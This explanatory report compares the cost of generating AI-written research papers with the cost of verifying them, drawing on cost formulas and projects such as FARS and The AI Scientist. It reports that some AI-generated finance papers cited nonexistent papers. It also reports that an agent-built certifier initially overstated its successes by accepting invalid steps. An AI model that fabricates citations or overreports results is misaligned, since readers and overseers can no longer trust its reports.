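# The cost of verifying a research result compared with the cost of generating it

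## Generating and verifying a result: what is counted

The generation cost of a research result is the compute, money, human hours and elapsed time spent producing it, including failed attempts. Its verification cost is the amount of these same resources that people then spend deciding whether others can rely on it. For most of the history of science, the generation cost was much higher. A paper took months of skilled work to produce, and a referee spent some hours reviewing it. Ma (2026) points out in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that this high cost also acted as a rough filter, since few people would go to that trouble for something worthless.

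Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can write prose and code, have changed this. Developers now run them as agents, which repeatedly call a tool, read the result and choose the next step. Some of these agents choose an idea, write the code, run the experiment and draft the manuscript in hours, for tens to thousands of dollars. Ma judges that the cost of checking such a paper has not fallen nearly as much.

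When a scientist tests her own code before releasing a paper, the hours count as generation because the testing is part of finishing the product. These hours can be substantial. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites a survey of scientists who report that AI saves them time, in which 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking what the AI produced. AI agents also check their own work. In *DISCERN* (2026), a test of whether agents can work like scientists, checks made up 2.7 to 11.4 percent of the code cells the agents ran, depending on the model. The dollar figures in *DISCERN* cover producing results but not grading or verifying them. A published price for an AI-made result therefore often covers generation at most.

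### What a result is made of

An AI-produced result usually has four parts: a claim, such as that a new training method lowers a model's error rate; the code that ran the experiment; the data that went in or came out; and a text explaining the work and supporting the claim. Each part can look fine but be faulty. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, lists code that runs without errors but implements the wrong algorithm, and polished figures that misrepresent the data. The claim may rest on a weak baseline (the older method the new one is compared with), or on the best of many attempts when the text mentions only one.

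People checking a result often do not get everything they need to reproduce it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 research systems, most of them in computing and machine learning. About 83 percent release code, but only 38 percent release the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or the execution traces that would let someone reproduce a particular run. The sample is small and the coding of some categories was shaky, but the two coders agreed best on which artifacts were released.

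Ma separates three questions that a reviewer faces: whether the claim is new, whether it matters, and whether the evidence and reasoning support it. Here, verifying a result means checking the third, and a result that passes is sound. Experts can often form a first view of novelty and importance from an abstract and a figure. Checking the support takes longer, because the checker has to trace the argument through the methods, assumptions and data.

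### The verification ladder

Checks differ enormously in depth, but people tend to use "verified" for all of them. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose an eight-level ladder that ties each kind of check to the statement it can support. They want a shared public record that labels a short note differently from a month-long replication, so that many shallow endorsements cannot outweigh one detailed audit.

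| Level | What the checker does | What the checker may then say |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Relevance note | Notes the topic, audience and relation to other work | This bears on a given subject |
| 1. Comprehension | Works out the claims, assumptions and limits | This is what the paper argues |
| 2. Claim check | Checks one proof step, citation, figure or assumption | I checked this component |
| 3. Technical audit | Examines a substantial part of the proof, method or statistics | I audited these parts, under these conditions |
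| 4. Artifact execution | Runs the released code or inspects the supplied data | The supplied material produces these outputs |
| 5. Reproduction | Recreates the results with much the same data and procedure | The reported analysis can, or cannot, be reproduced |
| 6. Independent replication | Tests the claim with independently generated evidence | The finding does, or does not, generalize here |
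| 7. Downstream validation | Uses, extends or deploys the result | It proved useful or valid in this context |

Several common terms correspond to levels on this ladder. Review means judging a paper by reading it, which covers levels 1 and 2 and sometimes 3. An audit, level 3, is a close check of selected claims against the code, data, logs or proofs behind them. Re-execution, level 4, means running the original code on the original data. Reimplementation, in which the checker writes new code from the paper's description, is closest to level 5. Replication, level 6, uses newly collected data or a newly run experiment. Robustness analysis, which repeats an analysis under other defensible choices, has no level of its own.

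Someone who has run a paper's released code may report that it prints the numbers in the paper, but not that the finding is true, because a bug gives the same wrong answer on the second run as on the first. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, likewise cautions against treating lists of problems that AI has solved as a success rate, because an author's own disclosure, an expert's reading and a machine check support different claims.

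Zong and Zhang concede that one ladder cannot fit every science, and height on it is a poor guide to certainty. In mathematics, a complete check of the proof is enough to establish the result, and there is nothing to replicate. Ding and colleagues instead rank checks by how hard it is for the system under test to pass without being right. Programs that verify formal proofs rank highest, followed by executable tests and then by physical experiments and simulators. A human expert's judgment ranks sixth of eight tiers, below automatic tests, because persuasive writing can mislead a reader but not a test. The model's own assessment of its work ranks last. A description of a check therefore needs to include both how much of the result it covers and how easily a bad result could pass it.

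### Money, expert hours, elapsed time

The comparison also depends on whether it counts money, expert hours or elapsed time. In an invented example, a laboratory lets an agent run a training experiment for two weeks, using $20,000 of compute and one hour of human supervision. A specialist then audits the code for ten hours at $100 an hour, but cannot start for six weeks. The result cost about twenty times as much to generate as to check, but the check took ten times as many expert hours. It also took about three times as long from start to finish, nearly all of it waiting. If the specialist had re-run the experiment instead, the check would have cost another $20,000 and taken perhaps an hour of attention, and the money ratio would have been about one to one.

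Converting all costs into dollars at an hourly wage works as long as more experts can be hired at that wage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) traces the rising cost of verification to the scarcity of the right expertise and the delay before the world gives feedback, neither of which more compute removes. It also allows for tasks that someone could technically verify but that would never be worth the expense. Peer review looks nearly free in dollars because journals mostly do not pay referees, but in Achim's model the system is limited by the supply of volunteer hours.

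A ratio also doesn't show how large the costs are. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured the cost of generating misinformation articles with AI and of fact-checking them with another AI agent. With two of the cheapest generators, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and over 20 cents to check, a ratio above 100. But a thousand such checks cost a few hundred dollars and require no expert. A ratio of two to one can be a far worse problem when it is measured in the hours of a dozen specialists.

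### The cost of one sound result

Most candidates do not survive checking, so the price of a single check understates what a reliable result costs. Five quantities are enough to work it out:

- g, the generation cost of one candidate result
- v, the cost of verifying one candidate
- p, the base rate, or share of candidates that are sound before anyone checks
- s, the chance that a sound candidate passes the check
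- f, the chance that an unsound candidate passes it

Each candidate costs g + v, and each yields a sound, accepted result with probability p × s. Hence:

cost per sound accepted result = (g + v) / (p × s)

Accepted results also include the unsound ones that slipped through, which happens with probability (1 − p) × f. So:

sound share of accepted results = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The first formula inverts a result in *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) on how many discoveries a system can make on a fixed budget when it must check everything it generates. *NOVA* counts only new discoveries, so its p is smaller than the share of candidates that are correct when a system keeps finding the same things.

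In an invented example, a candidate paper costs $15 to generate and $600 to verify, based on six hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. The check passes 90 percent of sound papers and 10 percent of unsound ones.

| | Half of candidates sound (p = 0.5) | One in twenty sound (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per sound accepted result | $1,367 | $13,667 |
| The same if generation were free | $1,333 | $13,333 |
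| The same if verification cost half as much | $700 | $7,000 |
| Sound share of accepted results | 90% | 32% |

If 50 of 1,000 candidate papers are sound, and a check correctly judges 90% of both sound and unsound papers, then 45 sound papers and 95 unsound ones pass. Only 45 of the 140 accepted papers, or 32%, are sound.

If generation were free, the cost of each sound result would fall by $333 from $13,667, or about 2 percent. The expert time would not change. Each sound result would still take 133 hours to verify, which is 22 weeks for an expert who can spare six hours a week. The cost of the check and, above all, the base rate have a much larger effect on the total.

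Restoring the sound share to 90 percent is harder. When one candidate in twenty is sound, the check would have to pass about 0.5 percent of unsound papers instead of 10 percent, a nineteenfold improvement. Avestimehr and colleagues call this problem the contamination trap. As a field uses up its easy discoveries, p falls, and a check that was good enough before starts to pass more unsound results than sound ones. Avestimehr and colleagues also sketch how extra effort might make the check stricter, with the false-pass rate falling as some power of the effort. If the rate fell in inverse proportion to effort, the $600 check would become an $11,400 check, and each sound result would cost about $254,000. They call the formula stylized, and nobody knows the true exponent for research papers, but it is clear enough that a stricter check would cost more.

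A fall in g can also change p. In Achim's model, strong researchers could once show their ability by producing ambitious work, but easier production lets weaker researchers imitate them. Past a certain point, total verified knowledge stops growing and may shrink, even if editors assign referees optimally. In the model, easier production does this harm only when editors cannot see quality directly.

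The formula assumes that an expert checks every candidate, but in practice a cheap filter can go first. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how much expert reading this saves. For each sound candidate they receive, experts must read 1 + (1 − p)f / (ps) candidates, where s and f are now the shares of sound and unsound candidates that the filter passes. This is the reciprocal of the sound share among the candidates that pass. With no filter and p = 0.05, the experts read 20. Nie and colleagues tested AI filters on research-level mathematics, tuned to lose no more than 5 percent of valid solutions. A simple vote among repeated AI judgments rejected about 36 percent of the invalid ones, and their own method rejected 58 percent. At p = 0.05, those rates would cut the reading from 20 candidates to roughly 14 and 9. They also warn against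 judging a filter by its accuracy, since at that base rate a filter that rejects everything is right 95 percent of the time.

Real values of p are hard to find because laboratories announce successes and seldom say how many attempts failed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is an exception. It tested five AI systems on the same 68 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time per problem. Each solution had to be a formal proof that a program called Lean could check step by step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four systems solved none. Here v is close to zero and a false proof has almost no chance of passing, so the formula reduces to g / p, which for GPT-6 Astra is still up to $10,200 per problem solved.

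### When checking is easier than finding

Most people expect checking an answer to be easier than finding it. This is true of sudoku, where a grid may take an hour to fill in and a minute to check, because the rules and the printed clues are enough to check it. The rules set 27 conditions, one for each row, column and box. A grid that meets them all and keeps the clues is correct, no matter who filled it in or how.

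Other tasks lack this property. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives examples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking somebody else's data-processing script takes about as long as writing one. Some claims take longer to test than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

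Work done in advance can also make a result easier to verify. An answer key makes a mathematics competition trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases does the same for a programming exercise, but someone has to prepare them. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier benchmark of open problems that relied on what they call a generator–verifier gap. Each solution was a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find and easy to test. Its makers had to write a separate checking program for every problem, and in July 2026 they withdrew two problems because the programs could not recognize correct answers reliably enough. Most open problems do not fit this format because they call for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test.

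A proof in ordinary prose has no such gap. In the second round of First Proof, a project that sets AI systems unpublished research problems, the organizers had 39 AI solutions to grade. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that they used about 30 expert referees, with two or three reading each solution independently. That makes between 78 and 117 readings. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the organizers would have to repeat this effort for every new system.

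An empirical paper is even less like a sudoku, because no list of conditions can guarantee that it is right. The checker has to think of what might have gone wrong before looking for it. For example, the test data may have leaked into the training data, or a citation may point to a paper that does not exist. Prose makes checking slower because, as Ma argues, each new reader has to rebuild the structure of the argument from the text. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how far evaluation is easier than generation for open-ended work in general.

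An alleged error in a solution can be easier to check than the whole solution, because it points to a specific flaw at a specific step. Nie and colleagues had the same AI model judge mathematical solutions in two ways, first as whole solutions and then one alleged error at a time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on single alleged errors. But a person or a model still has to search the whole solution for possible errors, and many of those turn out to be false alarms that take time to dismiss.

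## What AI-written papers cost to produce

Published prices for an AI-written paper range from about $15 to more than $1,000. They are hard to compare because some cover a single successful paper and others cover a whole run, including its failures. Several well-documented projects report hours but no dollar figure.

### The AI Scientist and FARS

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with several university groups, was one of the first systems to go from an idea to a finished manuscript by itself. Its 2024 version produced papers for about $15 each, the lowest price that *AI for Auto-Research* gives for a fully automated system. The research in each paper was small. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people gave this version working code for a simple training run, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare.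 The system then edited the code to run up to five experiments of up to two hours each.

A later version writes its own starting code and tries many variants of an experiment, building on the most promising one at each stage. It takes from several hours to more than 15 hours to produce a paper. With the organizers' consent, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions. One of the three scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The system produced that paper within 15 hours, and Jeff Clune, one of its developers, put the cost at around $140, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. Jodi Schneider, an information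 scientist outside the project, told the magazine that a graduate student might need a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper.

The team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. Lu and colleagues also found that scores from their automated reviewer rose when they allowed more experiments per paper, so very cheap papers are probably weaker.

Analemma, a Chinese company, ran its Fully Automated Research System (FARS) on a much larger scale. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that propose a hypothesis, plan the experiments, run them on a cluster of 160 Nvidia GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) and write the paper. People suggested nine topics at the start and did not intervene after that. The run began on 12 February 2026 and lasted more than 417 hours, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), a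 study of the system's output. FARS finished 166 papers, about one every two and a half hours, though a single project could take much longer because many ran side by side.

The dollar figures for FARS come from secondary accounts. *From FARS to Vibe Research*, a student blog by Ghebremeskel, Goredema and colleagues that draws on Analemma's announcement, puts the whole run at $186,000, or about $1,120 per paper. AI Agent Research Hub's *How Claude Code AI Agents Generated 100 Research Papers in 10 Days* gives roughly $104,000 for the first 100 papers, or $1,040 each. Both are close to the price of around $1,000 per paper in the blog post *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?*, so that often-repeated figure is the cost of one paper, not a batch.

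That price may not include the GPUs. AI Agent Research Hub links the $104,000 to the 11.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) that the language models processed. If all 160 GPUs were busy for 417 hours, they used about 66,700 GPU-hours, or 400 per paper. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would add $800 and bring the cost to about $1,900 per paper.

Human review of the papers took 23 days, compared with 17 days for generating them. Between 21 March and 12 April 2026, more than 50 volunteers wrote 282 reviews, but 26 of the 166 papers received none. Tang and colleagues report that the reviewers found some strong papers but repeatedly encountered narrow experiments, weak methods and lapses of integrity.

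### Projects that report hours

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, automated the writing of papers about signals in company accounts that predict stock returns. They started with 31,460 candidate signals. Removing duplicates and candidates with too little data left 17,074. Increasingly strict statistical tests left 183, and a comparison with more than 200 known signals left 96. They used language models only after this screening, to name each signal, give an economic explanation for it and write the text, which included some citations to papers that do not exist.

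The journal version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), used 95 signals. A newer model wrote four papers on each signal, each with a different explanation of the same results. It produced the 380 papers in roughly 12 hours, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*.

The 380 papers contain only 95 sets of results, so confirming one set checks the numbers in four papers. It doesn't validate the explanations, because the model wrote all of them after the results were in. Even if the numbers are correct, the signals may predict less well in new data. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite earlier research in which such signals kept only about half of their predictive power outside the original data.

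Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reports all five runs in a series, good or bad. The research agent is an ordinary commercial coding agent working on a laptop. It receives an instruction document and writes about 15 candidate questions. A different AI model criticizes the agent's five best questions, and the agent then picks one, carries out the study and writes the paper. A model from another developer re-runs the study and reviews the draft, and the agent revises the paper. People gave no research advice in any run.

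The agent needed 6.5 to 11.7 active hours to reach a draft. The AI review took 20 to 73 minutes, or about 7 percent of the drafting time over the five runs. In every run the reviewer reproduced the reported numbers and objected mainly to the conclusions the agent had drawn from them. One draft's abstract presented a gain from adding satellite data, although control tests with scrambled data had produced changes just as large. The agent withdrew the claim in its revision. Two other AI models, which read only the finished papers, rated them at or near workshop level. Fujimura plans a separate human evaluation.

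The fastest case had more human involvement. Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, used an agent to study the growth in submissions to arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before peer review (Contaldi 2026). The agent went from his first question to a complete draft in about 3.75 hours, including 80 minutes of downloading data while other work continued. Contaldi stepped in about 60 times. He estimates that the same analysis would have taken at least a working week by conventional means, which would make the agent about ten times faster, but nobody timed a conventional version.

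| Project | Output | Reported cost | What the figure covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, 2024 version | One machine learning paper | About $15 | Generating one paper | The starting code that people wrote; human checking |
| The AI Scientist, later version | The paper that passed workshop review | About $140; within 15 hours | That paper, by Clune's estimate | The two rejected papers; human selection |
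| FARS | 166 AI papers | About $186,000; 417 hours | The whole run, including hypotheses that produced no paper | Possibly the GPUs; building the system; human review |
| Novy-Marx and Velikov | 380 finance papers | Roughly 12 hours | Generating hypotheses and manuscripts | Model fees; building the statistical tests |
| Fujimura | Five papers on environmental questions | 6.5 to 11.7 active hours each; about $2 in fees each | Work up to the draft; one AI critique | Subscriptions; waiting time; 13 earlier development runs |
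| Contaldi | One statistical paper | 3.75 hours | First question to complete draft | Model fees; the author's own hours; later checking |

### Costs that the prices hide

Failed attempts are the cost most easily left out. The FARS total includes them. Its first 100 papers came from 244 hypotheses, so the total divided by the number of finished papers also covers the 144 hypotheses that didn't produce one. Clune's $140 is the cost of one paper. If the two rejected papers cost the same, the team spent $420 for one acceptance, not counting anything it dropped earlier.

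Lu and colleagues also picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage and submitted only papers whose code ran and correctly implemented the idea. Without this filtering, they write, the system would still have produced the same three papers, but among others and at a greater total cost. Three members of the team read generated papers or checked their code to make the selection, and no published price includes the hours they spent on this expert verification. Because the team had already removed much of the unsound work, one acceptance in three is weak evidence of how often the unfiltered output would be accepted.

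Development is also a cost. Sakana AI describes a year and a half of work on The AI Scientist. Fujimura's five runs followed 13 development runs, and Novy-Marx and Velikov relied on a testing protocol they had published earlier. Once a system exists, these costs matter little for the next paper, but they can far exceed the price of the first few.

Supervision costs little when a system can be left alone for days, but it becomes expensive when the system needs steering. If each of Contaldi's 60 interactions took two minutes, he spent two hours on them. At $100 an hour, that is $200, more than Clune's estimate for an entire paper.

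A flat subscription fee doesn't show how much computing a run used. The $2 in Fujimura's accounts paid only for the critique of the questions, while the research agent ran on a subscription. The subscription's usage limits interrupted every run and in one case added 6.3 hours of waiting, so delays partly offset the savings in money.

### One corpus with estimates on both sides

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) wanted to see what research commercial coding agents would produce with almost no scientific direction. They estimate how much that research cost to produce and how long it would take to check.

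The researchers described a topic or a whole field to the agents, gave them papers, software and permission to find more, and told them to make correct and useful progress without stopping. The researchers contributed no scientific ideas, and the agents chose the problems. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and the agents were also told to provide a formal proof or repeat the computation wherever the subject allowed it. Thousands of agents ran on one machine over a few weeks, mostly using Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, two leading models of September 2026.

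On the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the researchers could have read in a week. Gusev and Bernal Neira later sorted the output into 45 potential papers, in five areas of optimization theory and physical science, and eight proposed programs of laboratory experiments on catalysts. Of the 45 papers, 22 are complete drafts, nine are summarized in one long document, and 14 are still notes. Most of the claims are modest, such as a sharper bound or a faster algorithm for a special case, but a few drafts claim to settle published conjectures.

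The agents used much of the computing to check their own work, which counts here as generation. When they wrote a paper, five fresh reviewers checked every stage until they found no major issue. The researchers roughly estimate that writing up a body of results took more tokens than obtaining it.

The checks caught serious mistakes. In one project, the agents built a program to certify lower bounds for optimization problems and first reported success on 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit by agents found that the program had accepted invalid steps, and only 188 of the original certificates held up. The agents repaired the program and tried again, certifying 203. Agents found every error that the researchers know of before any person had looked at the work. Gusev and Bernal Neira have since read part of the corpus and found no major scientific error, but they do not know how much of the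 rest is sound. They also have not yet checked that the formal proofs establish what the drafts claim.

The researchers paid $800 a month for two Claude and two ChatGPT subscriptions at $200 each. Developers also sell the same models at metered rates, charging for each token. At those rates, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000, about 19 times the subscription price, according to a program that analyzed the usage logs. This is a rough estimate, and the total was still rising as the runs continued.

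The difference does not prove that developers subsidize subscriptions, because metered prices also differ from the cost of the computing. One outside estimate for OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow put the price to a customer at several million dollars or more and OpenAI's own cost near one million. Still, another laboratory could not count on getting the same work for $800, because one provider repeatedly reset its usage limits during those weeks, which let the agents do more than the plans normally allow.

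Gusev and Bernal Neira assume that reviewing each of the 53 items takes three working days, enough to judge whether it is correct, new and useful and to check that any corrections are made. At that rate, the whole corpus would take one full-time reviewer roughly 160 working days, or over seven months. They did not measure the review time, and they think three days is more likely too low than too high, since that is short for a careful check of a paper-length draft.

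Dividing both sides by 53 gives a cost per item. The calculation below uses 24 working hours for the three days and an assumed rate of $100 an hour for an expert's time.

| Cost per item | At the subscription price | At metered rates |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | $15 | $283 |
| Verification (24 hours at $100) | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Verification divided by generation | 159 | 8.5 |
| Generation as a share of the total | 0.6% | 11% |

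Checking costs more than producing in both columns, and moderate changes to the assumptions do not reverse this. If review took one day per item instead of three, checking would cost 53 times as much as producing at the subscription price and 2.8 times as much at metered rates. If it took six days, the ratios would be 318 and 17. The two costs would be equal if an expert could review an item in nine minutes at the subscription price, or in 2.8 hours at metered rates.

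The choice of which items to count matters more at metered rates. Dividing the whole $15,000 among the 22 complete drafts gives about $680 each and lowers the ratio to 3.5. This overstates the cost of generating a draft, since some of the money went into the notes, but the other 23 of the 45 potential papers are not yet complete drafts and would cost more to finish.

The three days also include judging novelty and usefulness, so checking soundness alone would take less time. Formal proofs could shorten the check further, because a person would only have to compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper. Verifying the laboratory programs would take longer, because they are untested proposals and three days of desk review cannot show whether a catalyst will work.

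Four calendar weeks of generation created about 32 weeks of review for one person. Keeping pace would take eight full-time reviewers who together knew all the fields involved. The table leaves out the human time spent on generation, which went into writing prompts, restarting sessions and deciding which results to write up.

Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen about five- to tenfold each year on the benchmarks researchers have tracked, although the price of the most capable model has risen. If the metered cost per item fell tenfold, from $283 to $28, the ratio of verification cost to generation cost would rise from 8.5 to 85. The combined cost would fall by only about 10 percent, from $2,683 to $2,428, because the expert would still need 24 hours.

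## Re-running code and repeating computational experiments

Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate three expert days per item, assuming that a person does all the checking. AI agents can already do much of the work of re-running the authors' own code. Reimplementation, which is necessary when the authors released no code, fails more often. Both take computing time as well as labor, and the computing for a large experiment can cost more than most checkers could pay.

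### From the files to a verdict

A checker starts by collecting the files, and many papers do not supply all of them. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, had an AI agent look through 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 687 papers it could fully classify, 33 percent came with code, data and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Another 44 percent lacked the weights, so a checker would have to train the model again, and 13 percent had no code. About 5 percent depended on files that were unpublished or required payment, sign-up or permission to access.

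Next, the checker rebuilds the software environment, the specific versions of languages and libraries that the code needs. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, tested a system that checks a paper's claims and runs its code where it can. Of the 28 papers with code, 11 had missing files or other resources, 9 had environment failures and 7 had code that crashed while running, and some had more than one problem. The system could change library versions, file paths and launch settings but not the experiment itself. After up to three rounds of these repairs, it had completed at least one experiment from 14 of the 28 papers.

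Re-running a paper's code can take investigation. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of AI agents that re-run the code from social science papers, and describes the usual obstacles. One script may need a file that another produces, with no instructions on which to run first. A script may look for its data in a folder on the author's own computer. Some scripts display a figure without saving it, which leaves nothing to compare afterwards.

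The checker then matches the outputs to the paper. A reproduced table can have extra rows, different names or different rounding. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) found in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* that most of their largest apparent errors were unit differences, such as a published table in dollars and a dataset in cents. If the numbers still differ, someone has to find out why. The cause may be a mistake by the authors, a mistake by the checker, or chance.

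Doing all this by hand takes many people. Zhang and colleagues cite a project in which 347 researchers reproduced 110 social science papers. If each researcher spent one working day, that comes to about 25 hours per paper, though the project also tested the robustness of the findings. Some computing conferences recruit volunteers to run the code of accepted papers, a process called artifact evaluation, and these volunteers have to do the same chores.

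### Re-running released code

Zhang and colleagues built a system of three agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first sets up the environment and plans the order of the scripts, the second runs and repairs them, and the third compares the outputs with the paper and gives a score from 1 (the main findings do not reproduce) to 4 (they reproduce fully). On a sample of 30 papers, the average cost per paper was $1.67, of which setup took $0.33, running $1.04 and scoring $0.31. Over all 112 papers in the test, the average was $1.93. Using a cheaper model for the running step alone cut the average from $1.67 to $0.81, but the system then recognized 48 percent of the reproducible papers as reproducible, down from 72 percent.

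The scores matched those based on human reproduction reports for 44.6 percent of the papers. After Zhang and colleagues corrected some errors in the benchmark, the match rose to 50.9 percent. That is a weak result, because 51 of the 112 papers had the top score of 4, so a program that always answered 4 would have been right 45.5 percent of the time.

The agents are more useful for sorting papers into those that reproduce and those that do not. In the uncorrected benchmark, people reproduced the main findings of 92 papers but not those of another 20. The agents flagged 17 of the 20, a recall of 85 percent, but they also flagged 32 of the 92, so about two in three flags were false positives. Failed setups caused 14 of the 32, and choosing the wrong script or order caused another 7.

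If an expert needs one hour per paper, checking all 112 papers by hand takes 112 hours. Checking only the 49 papers that the agents flagged, including the false alarms, takes 49 hours plus about $216 in model fees, and misses three irreproducible papers. These figures slightly overstate the agents' performance. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents twice on every paper and used a correct run if there was one, and the first run otherwise, which nobody could do without already knowing the right answer.

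The one-hour time comes from a single case, a *Nature* article with a figure that depends on six linked scripts with 2,364 lines of code. A human expert took about an hour to assess it, and the agents took about 15 minutes. The researchers had installed one software package in advance and cut the number of model iterations from 500 to 2 because the full calculation took too long. The 15 minutes therefore include getting the code to work and comparing the figure, but not repeating the whole calculation.

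The agents were much better at recognizing reproducible papers when the original work was well documented. Zhang and colleagues rated 28 of the 112 papers as easy, meaning that the instructions were clear, at most two files needed small edits and the outputs were easy to identify. The agents recognized 86 percent of the reproducible papers in this group and 47 percent of those among the 48 hardest papers.

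Models newer than GPT-4o (2024) do better on this kind of task. Recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, a test in which agents re-run the released code of papers from several fields. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) starts from this result. But CORE-Bench includes only papers that its makers knew to be reproducible, so a near-perfect score does not show that agents would do as well on papers with missing files or broken instructions.

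Having people in charge also helped with earlier models. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Brodeur and colleagues at the Institute for Replication, which organizes researchers to re-check published social science. In that experiment, teams led by AI did worse than both human-only teams and teams with AI assistance.

### Execution as part of a review

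A checker who re-runs a whole package learns whether the code reproduces the paper's numbers, but still has to work out which claims those numbers support. Yue and colleagues' system starts from the claims. It uses OpenAI's gpt-5.5 to list them and compares them with earlier literature, the derivations, the code and the design of the experiments. It then plans runs for claims that only a run could settle. A run counts as evidence only if it uses the same data, measure and model as the claim. The system labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

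Yue and colleagues tested the system on 300 papers. It wrongly supported 6.8 percent of the claims that human annotators had marked as flawed or questionable. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, wrongly supported 15.3 percent with the same model and instructions. But the system also recognized fewer of the sound claims than Codex did, 77.6 percent compared with 81.7 percent.

The model calls cost $3.20 per paper on average. For papers where an experiment ran to completion, the average total was $14.40. Only 8 of those 14 papers yielded valid evidence for a claim, so each paper with usable evidence cost about $25, excluding spending on the 14 papers where no experiment finished. Running the code improved the system's judgments only slightly. On the 28 papers with code, the system wrongly supported 6.5 percent of bad claims when it ran the code and 8.0 percent when it didn't. By comparison,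 removing the literature search lowered the share of known issues found across all 300 papers by 14.6 percentage points.

Yue and colleagues also timed ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience as they reviewed 36 papers. Three different students reviewed each paper, one without help, one with a report from Codex and one with a report from FactReview. The times include reading the report and checking its evidence. The last column below assumes $100 an hour for the reviewer and leaves out model fees.

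| Condition | Minutes per paper | Known issues found | Minutes per issue | Reviewer's time in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 95.6 | 5.6 | 17.1 | $159 |
| Codex report | 33.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 | $56 |
| FactReview report | 24.8 | 9.4 | 2.6 | $41 |

With these numbers, a $3.20 report saves $118 of a reviewer's time. The comparison is probably biased toward FactReview, because annotators built the list of known issues from claims that its own software had extracted, removing bad entries and adding missing ones. The study also had few participants, all students. Still, the saving is large enough that some would remain even if the bias were considerable. This estimate covers only reviewing a paper with a prepared report, and most of these reports contained no result from running code.

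### Writing the code again

Reimplementation tests whether a paper's description is enough to produce the result, which re-execution cannot do. Kohler and colleagues tried this on 48 papers in economics and political science that the Institute for Replication had already found fully reproducible. One model extracted a description of the methods from each paper, with all results removed. A coding agent received this description, the original data and empty tables to fill in. It had no access to the paper or the original code, which averaged 5,599 lines. Software compared each new number with the published one.

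The researchers tested four models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and the openly available GLM-5, in seven combinations with different agent programs. GPT-5.4 running in a program called OpenCode performed best. Of the coefficients (estimated effect sizes) it produced, 91 percent had the same sign as the original, compared with 68 percent for always guessing "positive". More than 80 percent lay within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, roughly the range of uncertainty that the original authors would report. These figures leave out the 14 percent of coefficients that the agent failed to produce. Counting those as misses would lower the sign agreement to about 78 percent.

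The best agent was also the slowest and most expensive. Across agents, each doubling of the text a model generated was associated with a paper grade 0.17 points higher on a five-point scale. Kohler and colleagues did not vary effort experimentally, so this does not show that more effort would raise grades.

When the numbers disagreed, the most common cause was that the paper described its methods incompletely or incorrectly. In one case, the dataset coded Democrats as party 200, but the paper did not mention this. One agent guessed 100 and got a poor result, while another guessed 200 and did better. An AI model assigned the causes, and people who audited a sample confirmed 33 of 49 labels, so the exact shares are uncertain.

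A single failed reimplementation is therefore weak evidence against a paper. The same agent can also get different results from one run to the next. Kohler and colleagues had two agents repeat 20 papers until each had three runs. In 25 to 32 percent of the comparisons between runs of the same agent, the results differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. A checker who wants to rule out this noise has to pay for several runs, and then for someone to examine the remaining differences.

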